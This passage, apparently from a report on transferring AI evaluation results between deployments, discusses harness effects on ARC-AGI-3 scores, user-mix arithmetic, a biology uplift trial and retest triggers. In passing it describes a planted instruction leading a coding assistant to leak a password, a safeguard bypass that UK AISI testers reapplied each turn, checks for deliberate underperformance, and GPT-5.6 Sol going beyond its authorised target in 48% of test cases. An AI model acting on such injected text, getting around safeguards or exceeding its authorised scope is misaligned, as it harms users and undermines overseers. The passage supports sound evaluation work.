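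To argue that a result carries over to another deployment, somebody has to know what it depended on. The first airline's finding about manipulation is more likely to hold at the second airline than its finding about refunds, because people will try similar tricks on both agents. The second airline has its own refund rules, so an answer that was correct at the first may be made up at the second.

### Four ways to claim too much

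Brundage and colleagues describe their four abstraction errors as dangers in auditing frontier developers, but deployers can make the same mistakes when they borrow a result. The running examples could go wrong like this:

- **Portfolio blindness.** The developer has a good report on its public chat product and treats it as covering a version with weaker filters, which one large customer runs in its own data centre.
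- **Configuration drift.** The bank's evaluator tests the credit tool in March. In May, the vendor starts sending short files to a cheaper model, and the analysts see the same screen as before.
- **Non-compositional safety.** The coding assistant never sends passwords to strangers, and the build pipeline publishes only files that pass its checks. Once the firm connects them, a planted instruction gets the assistant to write a password into a file that the pipeline then publishes.
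- **Boundary mismatch.** The airline's agent refuses to reveal other passengers' bookings however hard testers push, but the vendor keeps the chat transcripts in a poorly protected database.

Configuration drift is particularly easy to miss because so many settings matter. Brundage and colleagues list the system's instructions, filters, search sources, tools, memory and rate limits, among others, and note that a company may change some of them only for certain users or at certain times of day. An evaluator who tests a copy of a system therefore needs to confirm that the copy matches the live one and record the settings so that somebody can repeat the check later.

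### When the harness changes

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two headline scores for the same model, 62.7% and 99.9%, published on the same day. The main difference is the harness. The Standard harness is the same for every developer's models and carries forward only the notes the model chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI-designed features that also preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long histories.

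The headline scores also come from different levels of reasoning effort, so the fairest comparison is along each row:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Switching from the Standard harness to the Provider Adapter adds about 36 percentage points at maximum reasoning effort and 45 at high effort. Even with no reasoning effort, the model does much better in the Provider Adapter than at maximum effort in the Standard harness.

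ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models under the same minimal conditions, and the Provider Adapter to see how well a model works with its own developer's features. Comparing a score from one with a score from the other can mislead. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that a widely repeated comparison, 99.9% for Astra against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, used scores from different harnesses, and that TNW's own launch coverage had repeated it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already shown how much the harness affected the older model's score.

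Likewise, if the research agent's developer gives it better memory after an outside evaluation, the agent may complete tasks it failed in the test, even though nobody has retrained the model.

#### What evaluators should disclose

In its May 2026 playbook, OpenAI asks evaluators to choose a harness that suits the claim they want to make. To find out what a model can do, they should use the strongest set-up a capable user would reasonably have. To compare models, they should keep the tasks, scoring and budget fixed, and use either one shared harness or a standard set of them. To test safeguards, they should make the strongest credible attack for the kind of attacker they have in mind.

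UK AISI's testers found a way around GPT-5.5's safeguards that worked on all the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had supplied, and built a custom harness to reapply it at every turn of a conversation. A test with simple prompts would have supported only a narrower claim about less determined attackers.

The playbook wants reports to include:

- the claim the evaluation is meant to support, and enough about the tasks to show what they test;
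- the model, its reasoning setting, tools, harness and safeguards;
- the budget, including tokens, attempts, time and cost;
- how the evaluators tried to draw out the model's best performance, and how closely the test matches the broader claim;
- how they checked for cheating, refusals, leaked answers, broken tasks and deliberate underperformance, and how any confirmed cases affected the score.

If performance is still rising when the budget runs out, the evaluators should call the score a lower bound. OpenAI has an interest in harnesses that show its models at their best, but readers need these details whichever company benefits. The playbook deliberately leaves open how to evaluate misalignment. This is a significant omission for the research agent, because a harness that lets a model work longer may also change how it misbehaves.

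### When the users change

Even with a complete description of the harness, a deployer can't tell whether the test resembled its own users. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from AAIMES Network, the international network of government evaluators, asks evaluators to also state whether a test represents typical users, specialists, malicious users or a particular setting such as healthcare, so that readers can judge how far the result generalises.

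A simple calculation shows why the mix of users matters. Suppose a support agent fails 1% of ordinary users and 8% of vulnerable ones, such as people who are distressed or not fluent in the language. These rates are invented for illustration. If v is the share of users who are vulnerable, then

overall failure rate = (1 − v) × 1% + v × 8%.

Consider an agent that fails in 8% of conversations with vulnerable users and 1% of conversations with other users. At an airline where 5% of users are vulnerable, its overall failure rate is 0.95% + 0.40% = 1.35%. At a hospital where 40% are vulnerable, it is 0.6% + 3.2% = 3.8%, almost three times as high, although the agent's failure rate for each group is the same in both places. A hospital that relied on the airline's average would expect 135 failures in 10,000 conversations and get 380, 320 of them with vulnerable patients.

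If the airline's evaluator had reported a rate for each group, the hospital could have calculated the 3.8% itself. Rates by group are easier to reuse than an average if the evaluator tests enough people in each group. A random sample of 300 airline conversations would include only about 15 with vulnerable users, and there is a 29% chance that all 15 would go well. It would be better to oversample vulnerable users, then weight each group by its share of the population when calculating the average.

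This method assumes that each group's failure rate stays the same in the new setting, which may be wrong. A patient frightened by a diagnosis may be harder to help than a passenger who has missed a flight, even if an evaluator would call both vulnerable.

A confidence interval does not cover the uncertainty in applying a result to another deployment. In AAIMES Network's example, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, with a 95% interval from 74% to 89%. That is the range to expect for similar questions. If a different group asks different kinds of questions, the true rate could easily fall outside it.

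### When the users' skill changes

Some evaluations measure how much a model helps a person do something dangerous, and the result may depend on how much that person already knows. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report the largest laboratory trial of this kind in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety classifiers off.

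Over eight weeks, the participants worked without human guidance on five laboratory tasks that model making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The main outcome was completing the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The difference was not significant.

The trial is better evidence against a very large effect than against a moderate one, and it does not show that the models made no difference. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without the models and 40% with them. Because so few people succeeded in either group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They later pooled the results from all five tasks and estimated that a novice with a language model was 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% credible interval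 from 0.74 to 2.62. The models might therefore have slightly reduced the success rate or more than doubled it.

The trial also doesn't show how much the models would have helped experts. The models often produced incorrect genetic sequences, and Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next. An expert might discard the errors and benefit from the rest, or might not need the help. The trial doesn't show the effect of later models either, and the newest one available, Claude Opus 4.1, became available only in the trial's last week. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate, because users will get better at asking for help and developers will connect models to tools that automate laboratory work.

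Results may not transfer between computer tasks and laboratory work either. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tests novices on written questions, coding and agentic tasks, none of which requires manual skill. In the laboratory trial, both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because physical techniques are easier to learn by watching someone do them.

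The Frontier Model Forum, which represents leading developers, helped fund the laboratory trial. It had one representative on the advisory board and was consulted on parts of the design, but had no authority over it. The researchers registered the main outcome in advance, and the staff who assessed the participants' work did not know which group each participant was in. These precautions make it less likely that the funder's interests affected the result. However, the trial studied novices, so its result is not informative about experts.

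### Can anyone afford to test every deployment?

The obvious objection to the non-transfer rule is that nobody could afford to follow it. Suppose 10,000 firms build on one model, the developer releases six versions a year, and each firm pays $50,000 to have each version tested from scratch. The firms would need 60,000 evaluations a year, at a total cost of $3 billion. The field that would do this testing has a few dozen organisations, according to the estimate NPR quoted.

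This is a good argument against repeating every test, but the rule only forbids assuming that an earlier result still holds. Many uses don't need an outside evaluator at all. Deployers can rely on an earlier result if they explain why it should still hold and check the parts that are most likely to differ.

A small local test can provide such a check. Suppose a vendor reports that planted instructions succeed against its coding agent 2% of the time, and a firm tries 100 similar attacks on its own setup. If nine succeed, the vendor's figure almost certainly does not apply to that firm. If two succeed, the result is consistent with the vendor's figure, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2% to 7%. A small test is therefore better at showing that a result does not hold locally than at confirming that it does. If a 7% failure rate would be unacceptable, the firm needs a larger test.

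Common reporting standards would make results easier to reuse. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes the Appia Foundation, which the company helped found and the Linux Foundation hosts. Appia plans to write modular criteria for assessing models, infrastructure and applications, so that evidence about one company's part is easier to reuse when other companies supply the rest. This could spare a bank's evaluator from interpreting a different kind of report from every supplier. However, OpenAI would benefit if customers accepted its evidence without question, so the criteria should also require developers to list what each deployer still has to test.

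#### What to reuse and what to test locally

The table suggests how to divide the work for each part of a deployment.

| Subject of the test | What a deployer can reuse | What needs a local test |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | Evidence that this version of the model can do something | Whether local tools or memory make it more capable |
| The developer's safeguards | Results for the same filters and access channel | Whether the deployer has changed the filters or opened a way around them |
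| Tools and permissions | The vendor's collection of known attacks | What the agent can reach with the credentials it actually has |
| Data | Methods for checking figures and references | Accuracy on the deployer's own files |
| Company policy | Results on how well the agent follows written rules in general | Whether it applies this company's rules correctly |
| Users | Failure rates for each group, as a first estimate | The deployment's own users, languages and requests |
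| Human review | The method of planting errors | How many errors these reviewers catch at their normal workload |

Evidence that a model can do something transfers more easily to other deployments than evidence that it cannot. If an evaluator gets a model to write a working exploit, every company using that version should assume the model has this ability and ask whether its own filters would stop someone from using it. If the model fails, it might still succeed with a better harness or a bigger budget. Likewise, a successful attack on a safeguard should worry everyone who relies on it, but a failed attack is reassuring only about attackers with similar skill and resources.

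The EU's Code of Practice allows limited reuse of results through its "similarly safe or safer" exemption, but this exemption concerns the systemic risks of models. It would not help a bank show that a tool tested on large companies' accounts can also read a bakery's accounts.

Anyone who uses a public benchmark also has to explain why it is relevant. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* tells evaluators to record what each benchmark measures and how that relates to their purpose, and to match real conditions of use as far as practical. It also warns that automation favours what a machine can easily score. Existing benchmarks are therefore likely to be weakest on questions such as whether a grieving passenger understood the answer, and human judges are most useful for those parts of a local test.

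### What should trigger a retest?

The deployer and the evaluator should agree on the triggers before the first test, when neither knows which changes will be inconvenient. A reasonable list would include the following:

- **The developer or vendor changes the model.** The deployer reruns its fixed set of local cases and asks for new results on capabilities and safeguards.
- **Someone changes the instructions, policy documents, filters or routing between models.** The evaluator repeats the tests that depend on that part, along with a few that should not have been affected.
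- **The system gains a tool, a permission or a longer memory.** Security testers attack an isolated copy again, because old attacks may now do more damage.
- **New users arrive.** A new language, country or customer group needs its own test cases, even if the software is identical.
- **People check less of the output.** This includes automatic approval, fewer reviewers and higher daily targets.
- **A serious incident or near miss occurs**, either in this deployment or in another one that uses the same components.
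- **Somebody finds a fault in the test.** As Kalkar and colleagues point out, a method can cease to be valid even though the system has not changed.

A new model can behave very differently from the last one, so an old report can be misleading. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none. Relying on Sol's result would have made Astra look worse than it was on this test, but with the next model an old result could hide a change for the worse. These are OpenAI's own figures for one kind of situation, so they don't prove that Astra will always stay within its limits.

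Not every change to an AI system requires a full evaluation. Brundage and colleagues want each certificate to state the conditions it depends on and what counts as a material change. Companies would warn auditors of changes in advance, and auditors would avoid overreacting to minor ones. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no consensus yet on how large a change in capability should trigger recertification.

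Small changes can also add up. Suppose a bank fully retests its tool only when an update raises the error rate by at least half a percentage point. Six updates that each add 0.4 points would take the rate from 2% to 4.4% without triggering a full retest. The bank should compare each new version with the one the outside evaluator tested, as well as the version it replaces.

### What can monitoring replace?

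Kalkar and colleagues want verification to continue after release and to draw on incidents and real-world use. Brundage and colleagues would set the frequency of checks by how quickly the thing being checked changes. Auditors would examine things that change slowly, such as a company's governance and safety culture, once or twice a year. Releases and serious incidents would trigger separate reviews, and software would continuously monitor settings and behaviour for changes.

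Good monitoring can replace some scheduled retests. If logs show that an airline's settings, users and requests have hardly changed, the airline has little reason to repeat the whole evaluation every quarter. Monitoring can also reveal attacks that no tester imagined, or new uses of the system. If Portuguese conversations rose suddenly, for instance, the airline would know to test its agent in Portuguese.

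Monitoring cannot replace testing before launch, because it finds a failure only after people have been exposed to it. Complaint counts also miss harms that nobody reports, such as wrongly refused refunds, and monitoring of any kind is poorly suited to rare disasters. Lin and colleagues note that showing a difference in severe crashes between automated and human drivers would take hundreds of millions of miles of driving. A research agent could do enormous damage long before its developer had a comparable record.
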